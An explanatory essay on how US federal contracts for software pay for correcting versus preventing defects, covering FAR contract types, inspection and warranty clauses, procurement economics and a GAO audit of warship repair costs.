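# Do government contracts for software and AI reward fixing failures over preventing them?

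## How do governments pay for software, and who pays to correct it?

Governments buy much of their software from private suppliers under written contracts. The US federal government says it is the world's largest buyer of goods and services. It spent over $750 billion on contracts of all kinds in fiscal year 2024, about 60 percent of it through the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026). A software contract sets what the supplier must deliver, how the agency will pay, and who pays for repairs if the product is faulty. Who pays for repairs may affect how carefully the supplier works. In theory, a supplier has more financial reason to avoid mistakes if it must repair them at its own expense than if it can bill the agency for the work.

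In an invented but ordinary case, a federal agency hires a company to build a system for processing benefit claims. The company delivers it, the agency tests and formally accepts it, and caseworkers start using it. Four months later, they notice that when two of them open the same file at once, the software discards one person's changes without warning. Some claimants have received the wrong amount. Finding the fault, rewriting the code, testing it again and repairing the damaged records will cost $4 million. The company's programmers made the mistake, and the agency's testers missed it. Does the company or the agency pay for the correction?

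The $4 million is the cost of remediation, which means correcting a defect or repairing its effects after the supplier delivers the product or the product fails. Prevention is work done before delivery or use that makes failure less likely, such as design review, testing and evaluation. A test with two people in one file would have been prevention and would probably have cost little.

### Splitting an overrun

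In the United States, who pays to correct software depends first on the type of contract. The main rulebook for federal purchasing, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), lists more than a dozen types, which differ mainly in how much of the risk of rising costs the supplier carries. Suppose the agency and the company expect the claims system to cost $100 million to build and agree on $8 million of profit, but the work goes badly and ends up costing $120 million.

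Under a cost-reimbursement contract, often called cost-plus, the agency pays the supplier's allowable costs (those that the rules and the contract let the supplier bill) and usually adds a fee, which is the supplier's profit. The agency owes the costs whether or not the supplier finishes the work. In a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the two sides set the fee in dollars at the start. If costs overrun to $120 million and the fee is $8 million, the agency pays $128 million and the supplier earns the same profit as it would have without the overrun. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the FAR says these contracts give suppliers "only a minimum incentive to control costs". Agencies can try to strengthen that incentive by making part of the fee variable. An incentive fee follows a formula tied to cost, schedule or performance, and an award fee depends on the agency's judgment of the work.

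Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the supplier pays for the whole overrun. If the agency agreed to pay $108 million and the supplier spends $120 million, the supplier loses $12 million. The supplier also keeps any savings. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a supplier that builds cybersecurity software for $90 million under a fixed price of $100 million keeps the other $10 million. The agency still bears some risk, because it may go without a system it needs if the supplier cannot or will not finish at a loss.

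Between the two lies the fixed-price incentive contract, in which buyer and supplier share overruns and savings against a target cost. The formula that divides them is the share line. With a 70/30 share line the agency takes 70 cents of each dollar of overrun and the supplier takes 30. There is also a ceiling price, above which the supplier pays everything; say the two sides set it at $125 million. If C is the final cost in millions of dollars, the agency pays

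C + 8 − 0.3 × (C − 100), but never more than 125.

If the system costs $120 million, the supplier's $6 million share of the overrun reduces its profit from $8 million to $2 million, and the agency pays $122 million. The price reaches the ceiling when the cost is about $124.3 million, and above that the contract works like a firm-fixed-price one. If the system costs $140 million, the agency pays $125 million and the supplier loses $15 million. The supplier's share of an overrun varies by contract. In the Congressional Research Service's example of a weapon system in early production, it is only 20 percent.

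| Contract | Agency pays at a cost of $120m | Supplier's profit | Supplier's part of the next dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | $128m | $8m | Nothing |
| Fixed-price incentive, 70/30, ceiling $125m | $122m | $2m | 30 cents, then all of it past $124.3m |
| Firm-fixed-price | $108m | Loss of $12m | All of it |

The last column matters most for prevention, because it gives the supplier's stake in one more dollar of cost, whatever caused it.

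Under the FAR, contracting officers, the officials who negotiate these terms, should use a fixed price when they can predict the risk with reasonable certainty, and cost reimbursement when they cannot define the requirements or estimate the cost well enough. New and difficult software therefore tends to fall under cost reimbursement, the type in which the supplier bears the least financial risk. Agencies can also use performance-based contracts, which pay for measured results, such as the share of the time that a system is available. They can avoid most FAR rules by signing other transaction agreements, as they have with some AI companies.

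### From inspection to acceptance

Inspection is the first chance to catch the fault behind the lost changes in the claims system. Under the FAR's standard clauses, the supplier must run an inspection system that the government finds acceptable, and the government may test the product wherever and whenever practicable. The FAR's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996) also requires the supplier to submit only products that it has inspected and found to conform to the contract. The corresponding clause for cost-reimbursement contracts lacks that sentence. For commercial products, the rewritten quality chapter of the FAR, the Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025), generally requires the agency to rely on the supplier's existing quality checks instead of testing the goods itself before the supplier offers them for acceptance.

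If the agency catches the fault at this stage, the contracting officer will ordinarily give the supplier a chance to correct it within the delivery schedule. The supplier must do so at no extra cost to the government unless the contract provides otherwise, as a cost-reimbursement contract may. If the schedule leaves no time for correction, the officer can accept the product with its defects at a lower price, or accept it conditionally, on the supplier's promise to finish by a certain date. With conditional acceptance, the officer should generally withhold at least enough to cover the estimated cost of the outstanding work and the profit on it.

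Acceptance is the buyer's formal agreement that the product meets the contract, after which the buyer has fewer remedies. Under the FAR's fixed-price clause, acceptance is conclusive except for "latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or where the contract provides otherwise. A latent defect is one that reasonable inspection at delivery could not have revealed. Any other defect present at acceptance is patent, and an agency that overlooks it usually loses its claim.

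The fixed-price version of the claims case therefore depends on what a reasonable inspection would have included. The supplier will argue that the defect was patent because any competent tester opens a file from two computers, while the agency will argue that the fault appeared only under real working conditions. If the agency wins, it can make the supplier correct the software at no extra charge or repay a fair part of the price. If the supplier does neither, it has ten days after notice of the failure, or longer if the contracting officer allows, before the agency may hire someone else at the supplier's expense.

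### The rule when the government reimburses costs

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency has a wider right to demand corrections than under a fixed price, but it pays for them. The FAR's *52.246-3 Inspection of Supplies-Cost-Reimbursement* (2001) lets the government demand correction of anything that failed to conform at delivery, whether the defect was patent or latent, for up to six months after acceptance or another period set by the contract. The supplier can include the correction in its allowable cost, but "no additional fee shall be paid". In the claims case, the agency is within its six months, so it can order the repair, and it then reimburses the whole $4 million. The supplier keeps its original $8 million fee and makes neither a profit nor a loss on the repair.

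The correction period can start without any decision by the agency. Unless the contract specifies otherwise, the FAR treats supplies as accepted 60 days after delivery if the government has not accepted them earlier. Once the correction period ends, the supplier no longer has to replace what was faulty at delivery, apart from some narrow exceptions and anything else the contract provides.

Under those exceptions, the supplier must correct its work at no charge, at any time. One covers fraud, lack of good faith or willful misconduct by the supplier's managerial personnel, meaning only people who run substantially all of the business, of a plant or of a major operation. The other covers the conduct of an employee whom the company hired or kept on after one of those managers had reasonable grounds to think the person habitually careless or unqualified. Neither covers an ordinary programming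 mistake by a competent programmer. If the supplier is slow to make a correction, the agency can have the work done elsewhere and charge the supplier any increased cost, reduce the fixed fee, or terminate the contract for default.

Agencies often buy software development as a service, paying for the programmers' work, and a different clause then applies. Under 52.246-5, the FAR clause for cost-reimbursement services, the government may require the supplier to redo defective work "for no additional fee", but the clause does not bar the supplier from billing the cost of the second attempt. If redoing the work would not fix the problem, the agency may reduce the fee to reflect the lower value of what it received. If the supplier fails to redo the work promptly, the agency can do so itself and deduct a fair amount from the fee. Under the fixed-price services clause, the agency can instead charge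 the supplier the cost directly related to performing the service. Unless the contract is terminated, the cost-reimbursement supplier of the claims system can therefore lose at most its $8 million fee under the services clause, while the fixed-price supplier has no such limit.

Another clause, 52.246-8, covers cost-reimbursement research and development whose main purpose is to deliver working items, not just designs or reports. Under the rewritten Department of Energy text, the only warranties a contracting officer may put into a cost-reimbursement contract are those in this clause and the supplies clause, unless the agency's own regulations authorize others.

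For fixed-price incentive contracts, the FAR has an alternate version of the fixed-price clause that includes the cost of correction in the cost the agency and supplier share until they settle the final price. If the build had already cost $120 million, the agency would pay $2.8 million of the $4 million repair before that settlement and the supplier would pay $1.2 million, even though the contract is called "fixed-price." After the settlement, the supplier would pay for the whole repair.

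These clauses are old, and an ongoing rewrite of the entire FAR has so far kept them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the council that maintains the FAR to cut it to what is required by statute or otherwise necessary. The council posted model replacement text that year, and virtually all agencies adopted it, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The model text for Part 46 keeps the inspection clauses under their old numbers and dates. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026. By late September the council had proposed eight of twelve planned rules, including the one on contract types but not yet the one on inspection, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The clause numbers may still change because the council is considering moving every clause from the 52.2 series to a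 new 52.4 series.

### Warranties, change orders and follow-on contracts

Under a warranty, the supplier promises to correct defects at its own expense for a stated period after delivery. This promise generally holds even after the buyer has inspected and accepted the product. The Department of Energy text lists fostering quality as one of the two main purposes of a warranty. But suppliers charge for taking on this liability, and contracting officers may agree to a warranty only if its benefits are in proportion to its cost. Warranties, the usual way to make suppliers pay for defects, are also nearly banned in cost-reimbursement contracts, where suppliers have the least at stake.

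A change order amends a contract after award to alter the work, and it usually raises the price. Agencies use one when the supplier built what the contract specified but the specification was wrong. Because the supplier is not at fault, it can expect a profit on the extra work, as it did on the original.

Agencies also pay for corrections through follow-on contracts. When the correction period has run out, or the agency has accepted a defect it should have seen, it has no claim under the old contract, but its caseworkers still need software that saves their changes. The agency buys the repair as new work, often from the company that wrote the code and knows it best. Many agencies have a maintenance contract for this purpose. The Congressional Research Service describes a hypothetical one for an aging computer system, at $2 million for the first year, with a new price each year after that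 because nobody can predict what old software will need. Under such a contract, the supplier can profit from fixing its own earlier mistakes, and its invoices need not separate those hours from other work.

### Defect, missing requirement or upgrade?

The FAR tests for a defect by whether the product conforms to the contract. That works fairly well for a pump with a cracked housing. Software does not crack or wear out, so a mistake in the code that surfaces in month four was there on the day of delivery, but it is often unclear whether it counts as a defect.

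Whether the lost changes in the claims system count as a defect depends on the specification, even though the code, the symptom and the $4 million repair are the same in every case. If the specification required that several caseworkers be able to edit a file at the same time, the lost changes are a defect. If it did not mention simultaneous editing, the supplier can say, with some justification, that it built what the agency asked for and that the agency left out a requirement. If it assigned one caseworker to each file, and the agency reorganized its offices after delivery so that two people now share the work, the agency wants an upgrade.

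What a warranty covers can also depend on who chose the design. Under the Department of Energy text, if the government specifies the design, the supplier's warranty usually covers only workmanship, materials and conformity to the specification. If the supplier chose the design, the warranty also covers whether the design is useful. Programmers and agency staff often work out a system's design together over months of meetings, so it can be hard to say afterwards who chose it.

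How much the label is worth depends on the contract. The figures below continue the same example, with the build already at $120 million, and are based on a change order earning the same 8 percent profit as the original work. The correction column applies only if the agency still has a right to the repair and, for the incentive contract, the final price is still open.

| Contract | Supplier's result if the $4m job is a correction | Supplier's result if it is a change order |
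|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | Breaks even | Gains $0.32m |
| Fixed-price incentive, 70/30 | Loses $1.2m | Gains $0.32m |
| Firm-fixed-price | Loses $4m | Gains $0.32m |

In a dispute over whether a problem is a defect, the supplier has only $320,000 at stake under a cost-plus contract, compared with $4.32 million under a firm fixed price. A fixed price therefore gives the supplier a stronger reason to prevent defects, but also a stronger reason to deny that a problem is one. The agency has the opposite interest, but it may be in a weak position to argue its case if its own staff wrote a vague specification.

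### What auditors can find out

Much of the evidence on what happens in practice comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which can use contracts and cost records to establish who paid whom for what. GAO's *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (2016), for example, examined how the government and shipbuilders split the cost of repairing defects on six recently delivered ships when the builders were responsible for those defects. It covered basic ship construction, which excluded complex onboard information technology because the government usually buys that separately and often has to correct it itself.

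Auditors cannot observe what the same ship would have cost under a different contract. Navy officials told GAO that paying for repairs after delivery made ships cheaper overall, presumably because builders who expect to pay for repairs themselves charge more at the start. GAO found that the Navy had no analysis to prove this. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the officials were right.

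GAO left out the first ship of each class because the Navy and Coast Guard tend to buy those under cost-reimbursement contracts, and because first ships usually have more defects, and different ones, than later ships. That was sensible for GAO's purpose. Agencies likely buy software in the same way, reimbursing costs on the projects they understand least, and those projects would probably have more defects under any contract. Anyone who simply counted failures by contract type would therefore attribute to the contract some failures caused by the difficulty of the work. Separating the two effects requires a theory of how suppliers respond to the way they are paid, and data on similar projects that agencies happened to buy on different terms.

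## Why might paying for repairs weaken the incentive to prevent failures?

A supplier deciding whether to test its software more thoroughly can compare the cost of the tests with what it would lose if the software failed. If the buyer pays for repairs, the supplier loses less from a failure and may even profit from one.

Suppose the company building the claims system could spend $1 million on a rehearsal before delivery, with hundreds of people using the software at once, and fix the faults it found. Without the rehearsal, there is a 60 percent chance of faults that will cost $10 million to repair later. The expected repair cost is therefore $6 million (60 percent of $10 million), and the rehearsal would reduce it to zero. The rehearsal would produce an average net saving of $5 million, but the company might still decide against it.

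### The supplier's calculation

Let c be the cost of prevention and D the amount by which it lowers the expected repair cost. The supplier bears a share a of the prevention cost and a share b of the repair cost, and it earns a fee at rate f on repairs. V is what prevention is worth to the supplier in other ways, mainly through a better reputation and penalties avoided. A supplier that cares only about money will invest in prevention if

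a·c < (b − f)·D + V.

The left side is the supplier's cost of prevention. On the right, b·D is the repair expense the supplier avoids, and f·D is the fee it loses because there is less to repair. The public gains whenever c is less than D, because fees and cost shares only move money between the agency and the supplier. This test understates the benefit of prevention, since D leaves out the harm to claimants who receive the wrong amount.

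The table applies the condition to the rehearsal under five contracts. It sets V at zero and f at 8 percent wherever the agency pays a fee on repairs.

| Contract | a | b | f | Supplier's gain from preventing | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, no fee on repairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | Indifferent |
| Cost-plus, repairs under a follow-on contract with a fee | 0 | 0 | 8% | −$0.48m | No |
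| Fixed price, agency buys repairs separately | 1 | 0 | 8% | −$1.48m | No |
| Fixed price with a full warranty | 1 | 1 | 0 | $5m | Yes |
| Supplier pays 30% of both costs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | $1.5m | Yes |

Under the cost-plus contract with no fee on repairs, which resembles the FAR's rule for supplies, the company earns the same profit whether or not it holds the rehearsal. If it can earn a fee on repairs through a follow-on contract, holding the rehearsal lowers its expected profit by $480,000. The agency could offer a fee on the rehearsal too, but at 8 percent that fee would be only $80,000.

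The company has the least reason to prevent failures when the contract has a fixed price and the agency pays separately for repairs, because the company then pays for the rehearsal and the agency pays for the failure. An agency can end up in this position by accepting a defect it should have noticed or by leaving a requirement out of the specification. Adding a full warranty to the same fixed price makes the rehearsal worth $5 million to the company. A fixed price is therefore a poor guide to the company's incentive to prevent failures unless we also know who pays for repairs.

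The 30 percent contract works because it applies the same share to both costs. When a and b are equal and f and V are zero, the share cancels out of the condition and leaves c < D, so the supplier invests exactly when the public would want it to. In theory this holds for any share, however small. But with a 1 percent share, the company would gain only $50,000 from the rehearsal, and its managers might not bother.

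Suppliers can also spend too much on prevention if they bear a larger share of repair costs than of building costs. Suppose an agency reimbursed all the costs of building a system but made the supplier pay for every repair. The supplier would be willing to spend $10 million of the agency's money to avoid $6 million of repairs. This is one possible argument for the FAR's near-ban on warranties in cost-reimbursement contracts.

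### How much is a good reputation worth?

In practice, V is rarely zero, because US agencies rate their suppliers' work and use the ratings to choose among later bidders, and many suppliers hope for repeat business. Suppose the company hopes to win another contract worth $8 million in profit, and a failure would lower its chance of winning by ten percentage points. Removing a 60 percent risk of failure is then worth $480,000 to the company (0.6 × 0.1 × $8 million), which exactly offsets the fee it would lose under the cost-plus contract with paid follow-on repairs. Under the fixed-price contract with separate repairs, a failure would have to lower its chance of winning by about 31 points to offset what it would lose by removing the risk.

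In construction, V can be much larger. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) describes the bonds that most owners require. If the contractor fails to build to the plans and specifications, the bonding company is liable, typically up to the full amount of the bid. A grossly negligent contractor then has great difficulty getting another bond, which effectively puts it out of business. Software suppliers usually have less at stake, and V shrinks further if the failure comes years after delivery, when the managers who skipped the tests may have moved on. V also depends on who is blamed, because a supplier that can plausibly describe a fault as a missing requirement may keep its good rating.

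### The cost of strong incentives

An agency might try to solve the problem by making suppliers bear more of every cost, but it seldom knows how much the work should cost or how hard the supplier is trying to keep costs down. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) presents an influential model of this lack of information. In the model, a firm's final cost is its natural cost minus what its managers save through effort. The firm knows its natural cost and its effort, while the government sees only the final cost.

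If the government reimburses a share B of each dollar a firm spends, the firm keeps 1 − B of each dollar it saves. Its managers will look for savings until the effort of saving another dollar outweighs that gain. They make no effort under a cost-plus contract, where B is 1, and make every worthwhile saving under a fixed-price contract, where B is 0. If further savings get harder to find at a steady rate, a firm that bears 30 percent of its costs will make 30 percent of the savings it would make under a fixed-price contract.

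However, a fixed price can make the government overpay. Suppose an efficient firm can do the job for $80 million and an inefficient one for $120 million, and the government cannot tell which is which. Any price that the inefficient firm would accept gives the efficient one at least $40 million of profit, and the taxes that pay for it have economic costs of their own. Laffont and Tirole propose offering a menu of contracts. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price, and the others choose contracts under which the government shares their costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), written when Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, reports that pure cost-plus contracts are generally not optimal in this model. It also cites later work showing that, under certain assumptions, offering just one fixed-price and one cost-reimbursement contract captures at least three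 quarters of the benefit of the full menu.

Effort in this basic model lowers production costs, whereas prevention often raises them. A fixed-price supplier can save $1 million by skipping the rehearsal, and it keeps the saving as profit if the agency cannot see the difference in quality. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, Laffont and Tirole found that this matters most for goods whose quality buyers discover only through use. Software with hidden faults is one of these goods. The government must then use a single tool, the share of costs it reimburses, to pursue both low cost and high quality. A government that cares a great deal about quality should reimburse more.

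This result is an important objection to the view that cost-plus contracts discourage prevention. In the investment condition, reimbursing costs lowers a, so prevention becomes cheaper for the supplier. The agency can also use a warranty, which raises b without changing a, but the warranty only works if the agency can show that a fault is a defect.

The prospect of future contracts can also discourage some kinds of prevention. If a supplier builds an automated testing system and its costs fall, the government may want to pay it less next time. According to the Academy, a supplier that expects this may prefer not to invest, and Tirole published a formal model of the problem in government procurement in 1986.

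### Work that the buyer cannot measure

An agency could also pay a bonus for good work, but only for work it can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks and not others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, an agency buying software can count finished features and missed deadlines, but it will have trouble judging how carefully the programmers reviewed the design until something breaks.

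For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work in their model is

B₁ − k·B₂.

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of new features is worth $1 and displaces half a unit of testing, and a unit of testing is worth $3. Each unit of features then adds $1 but displaces $1.50 worth of testing, so the formula gives −50 cents, and any bonus for features would leave the employer worse off.

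Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a contractor renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. If every hour spent on finishing on time is an hour not spent on detail, the best contract pays a flat amount with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as a reason homeowners so rarely include incentives for timely completion in their contracts. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that the design often changes during a renovation, which would make a deadline clause useless.

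A flat payment produces good work only if people do some of it without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they do, because workers may enjoy their job up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer prefers. Similarly, a supplier under a cost-plus contract with no fee on repairs neither gains nor loses by holding the rehearsal, so it will probably hold one if the contract calls for it or if its programmers take pride in their work. Professional norms therefore matter most when the financial incentive is close to zero. Once the supplier can earn a fee on repairs, those norms have to outweigh a financial reason to skip the tests.

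Under the same theory, it is better to give different people the tasks that are easy to measure and the tasks that are hard to measure. An agency could hire one company to write software, with bonuses for delivery, and pay another a flat amount to test it.

### Complex projects and incomplete designs

In the five cases, the supplier's carelessness causes the failure, but many failures begin with the buyer's design. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) presents a model, inspired by private construction, in which it is costly both to design a project completely and to renegotiate the contract when the design proves wrong. The paper concludes that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

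A simplified version, which Bajari and colleagues set out two years later, makes the tradeoff easy to see. A fixed price lowers the cost of production, but if the design needs changing, the two sides will haggle over the new price. Under a cost-plus contract they can adapt more easily. The buyer should therefore choose a fixed price if

saving in production cost > probability of a change × extra loss from renegotiating.

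If a fixed-price contract would save $10 million over a cost-plus contract but cost $25 million more to renegotiate, it is better only when the probability of a change is below 40 percent. The buyer can lower that probability by writing a more detailed design, but each added detail costs more on a complex project than on a simple one.

At some point, adding detail to a contract costs more than the changes it would avoid, and the buyer does better to fix problems as they appear. Testing can also cost more than it saves. Spending $1 million on tests to remove a 5 percent chance of a $2 million repair saves only $100,000 in repair costs on average. A large repair bill is therefore not proof that a supplier did too little prevention.

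Some design errors would have been much cheaper to catch early, though. On Boston's Big Dig highway project, 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts led to $1.6 billion in cost overruns, according to *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2006). The designers had used maps that left out a large sports arena and showed clear ground where the contractor was supposed to install utility lines.

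Private buyers seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis studied non-residential building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Private owners negotiated 44 percent of their contracts and awarded only 18 percent through open competitive bidding, and they were more likely to negotiate when projects were complex. Public owners used competitive bidding for 97 percent of theirs. The data don't include the form of each contract, so the researchers relied on industry sources to link negotiation with cost-plus contracts and bidding with fixed prices. The data also don't include how the buildings turned out, so the results show what private buyers chose but not whether those choices prevented failures.

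### Low bids and profitable changes

Competitive bidding can reward a supplier for keeping quiet about a flaw. Bajari and colleagues give the example of a contractor that is the only bidder to notice a mistake in the plans. The mistake will lead to a change worth $1 million in profit, so the contractor can afford to bid less than its rivals and will probably win. Preventing the problem by warning the buyer would cost very little in itself, but the contractor would lose the $1 million and its advantage over the other bidders.

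If several bidders notice the mistake, competition may return much of the profit to the buyer. Each firm will lower its bid because it expects to charge for the change later, so the buyer pays less at first and more afterwards. But the mistake remains in the plans, and when it is discovered, the buyer still has to pay for the disruption.

California's highway contracts show how bidders can do this. Each contractor quotes a unit price for every item, and the state multiplies those prices by its engineers' estimated quantities to find the lowest total. In an example from Bajari and colleagues' highway study, a contractor expects the job to need 5,000 tons more asphalt than the estimate and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk. It raises its asphalt price from $25 to $26.60 a ton and cuts its sidewalk price from $9 to $5 a square yard. Its total bid stays at $715,250, but it can expect to receive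 $20,000 more than it would at the original prices.

In the actual contracts, final payments averaged 4.8 percent more than the winning bid and sometimes exceeded it by over 50 percent. Yet such lopsided pricing accounted for only a modest part of contractors' markups. The state can reject bids with suspicious prices, and it can renegotiate an item's price if the quantity differs from the estimate by more than a quarter. Changes also cost contractors money because they disrupt the work and lead to disputes. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014), the published version of the study, puts these adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid.

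Highway contractors, then, have reasons both to exploit contract changes and to dislike them, and they raise their bids to cover the expected trouble. Software buyers may be easier to exploit. California can compare a quoted price for asphalt with hundreds of earlier ones, but an agency usually has far fewer comparable prices when a supplier quotes for changing custom code.

### Supplier lock-in

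A supplier can charge more for repairs once its software is in use, because switching to another company is expensive. Suppose a rival would have to spend $5 million learning how the claims system works before it could carry out the $10 million repair. The rival would have to charge at least $15 million to avoid a loss, so the original supplier could charge almost that much and make nearly $5 million, a profit of about 50 percent on the cost of the repair instead of 8 percent. If the supplier had a 60 percent chance of getting that job, holding the rehearsal would lose it about $3 million in expected profit.

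This calculation applies when the two sides negotiate a fixed price for the repair. If the agency instead reimburses the supplier's costs and limits its fee, the supplier has less room to exploit its position. Either way, lock-in weakens the effect of reputation, since an agency that can't afford to switch has to keep hiring a supplier that has let it down. A company that expects to profit from later repairs may also bid very low to win the original contract, which makes it hard for more careful companies to compete on price.

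### Why buyers may not ask for prevention

Agencies can require prevention and pay for it directly, but their managers may have little reason to do so. MIT management scholars Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe this problem in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. Over about a decade, they conducted more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries such as oil, cars and telecommunications.

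In Repenning and Sterman's model, an organization's output depends on how many hours people work and how capable its processes are. Managers who fall behind can ask people to work harder, or they can improve the process. Improvement usually has longer-lasting benefits, but improving something as complex as product development can take several years. Skipping maintenance, training or documentation frees time immediately, and the damage comes later. A software engineer who leaves out the documentation may finish on time, then lose time weeks or months later when she returns to fix bugs. As the process gets worse, people have to work harder to meet their targets and have even less time to improve it. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap".

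Managers can easily learn the wrong lesson from pressuring a team to produce more. Suppose a manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each person and pressures the team to deliver it. People find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting back on training and improvement. The manager sees only that output has risen by six hours' worth, and so overestimates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three.

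The companies also tended to promote people who rescued troubled projects. According to Repenning and Sterman, senior management gradually fills up with people who built their reputations in emergencies and who favor others like themselves. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company explaining why prevention earned so little recognition.

Repenning and Sterman studied companies, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to government. But the official who approves the rehearsal for the claims system has a similar problem. The official can see the $1 million and the later launch date immediately. If the rehearsal works, nothing goes wrong, and it is hard to prove that anything would have. However, everyone notices when a supplier repairs a broken system over a weekend. If the agency then gives the supplier a high rating for responsiveness, V could even become negative,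 because the supplier would gain more goodwill from the repair than from preventing the failure.

Some organizations do escape the trap of repairing failures instead of preventing them. Repenning and Sterman describe two. One was the chemical company Du Pont, where an internal study in 1991 found that its maintenance record lagged behind those of the best companies. An agency could similarly compare its suppliers' testing and defect records, which would give its managers evidence about prevention before a system fails.

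## Do suppliers profit from correcting their own defects, and do warranties stop it?

GAO found that on four of the six ships in its 2016 audit, the builders earned a profit or fee of 1 to 10 percent for correcting defects they were responsible for. The audit covers only basic ship construction, not the complex information technology on board. It is still relevant to software contracts because it shows how much a supplier's own mistakes cost it under different contract terms.

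GAO picked four Navy ships and two Coast Guard ships, none the first of its class. Six ships are too few to represent all shipbuilding, but their contracts covered more than 20 vessels, and every Navy shipbuilding contract has a similar clause on defects. The data are a bigger problem, because the crews' records rarely separated the builder's defects from the government's and often gave no repair cost. The totals therefore include only the repairs GAO could trace.

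Five of the six ships had a guaranty, a Navy clause that requires the builder to correct its own defects for a set period after delivery, generally 8 to 12 months, up to a dollar limit. Unlike a warranty, a guaranty doesn't settle who pays for the work. Once repairs reach the limit, the builder doesn't have to make any more under that contract, and the Navy generally hires it to do the rest under another.

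| Ship | Construction contract | Repairs GAO could count | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPD 25, Navy transport ship | Fixed-price incentive | $4.8m | Navy about $4.2m, builder $578,000 |
| Littoral Combat Ship 3, Navy | Fixed-price incentive | Up to $100,000 | Navy, for almost all repairs, counted or not |
| Littoral Combat Ship 4, Navy | Fixed-price incentive | None | Navy, for almost all repairs |
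| National Security Cutter 4, Coast Guard | Fixed-price incentive, with repairs reimbursed separately | $588,000 | Coast Guard, including a fee |
| DDG 112, Navy destroyer | Firm-fixed-price | $459,000 | Builder, but the Navy paid $902,000 for the builder's engineer |
| Fast Response Cutter 6, Coast Guard | Fixed-price, adjustable for certain costs | Over $1.5m | Builder, but the Coast Guard paid $629,315 for the warranty |

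On the four ships with fixed-price incentive contracts, the government paid about $4.9 million, or 89 percent, of the counted repair costs. That percentage mostly reflects one ship, LPD 25, which accounts for $4.8 million of the roughly $5.5 million counted. It is probably too low for the other three ships, because the government paid for most of their repairs through other arrangements and did not record the amounts.

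### How the share line worked on LPD 25

Soon after LPD 25 was delivered, the paint on its hull began to peel. The Navy determined that the builder had not prepared the surface properly before applying a second coat. The builder repainted the ship and billed the Navy, which paid $315,000.

The Navy paid because the contract treated such repairs as part of the cost of building the ship, which the two sides divided by a share line. The builder bore 15 percent of any overrun up to 3 percent of the target cost, 30 percent of the next five points, and 40 percent of anything beyond that until the price reached its ceiling. The ship ran 32 percent over its target, so the builder's share, as a percentage of the target cost, was

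0.15 × 3 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.40 × 24 = 11.55,

or about 12 percent. GAO applied that 12 percent to every part of the ship, including the repairs. On the first $1 million of repairs, the builder therefore lost $120,000 of profit and the Navy paid $880,000.

The builder's incentive depends on its share of the next dollar of cost, not on its average share. With the overrun already well past 8 percent, avoiding $1 million of repairs would have saved the builder at least $400,000, and more once the ship passed its ceiling price, as it eventually did. The contract thus gave the builder a stronger reason to prevent the first $1 million of defects than the $120,000 suggests.

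The Navy's contract for the ship gave the builder almost no reason to prevent defects beyond the original repair limit. That limit was $1 million, but the government found $4.8 million of defects. The Navy raised the limit to match, added the extra $3.8 million to both the target cost and the ceiling on what it would pay, and increased the target profit. According to GAO, the builder lost slightly less profit on the ship as a result of these changes.

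On Littoral Combat Ships 3 and 4, the Navy accepted lower limits on the builders' liability for defects in exchange for lower construction costs. The limit fell from $1 million to $100,000 on one ship and to zero on the other. After delivery, the Navy paid to correct almost all of the builders' defects through orders that reimbursed the builders' costs. It spent $46 million on one ship and $77 million on the other under these agreements, which also covered unfinished construction, tests and trials. Nobody tracked how much went to correcting the builders' mistakes. These terms come close to the worst case in the investment condition, in which the supplier helps pay for prevention but earns a fee on repairs.

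### A warranty that returned more than it cost

For its sixth Fast Response Cutter, a $39 million patrol vessel, the Coast Guard paid $629,315 for a warranty when it awarded the contract. The warranty let it demand any number of repairs during the first year at the builder's expense. By the time of GAO's audit, it had claimed over $1.5 million in repairs, which GAO calculated as a return of 145 percent. Across 58 planned cutters, the Coast Guard expected to pay about $35 million for warranties and receive about $60 million in repairs. Claims on the first 13 cutters were on course to exceed that repair estimate.

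The warranty also seems to have changed what the builder did. Its representatives told GAO that the terms forced them to obtain matching warranties from their own suppliers. Those warranties proved valuable on the second and third cutters, where the Coast Guard claimed over $10 million, mostly for engine problems that the engine supplier paid to fix. The Coast Guard's warranty also gave the builder a financial reason to prevent failures. When a defect affected the whole class, the builder corrected it on cutters still under construction to avoid later claims.

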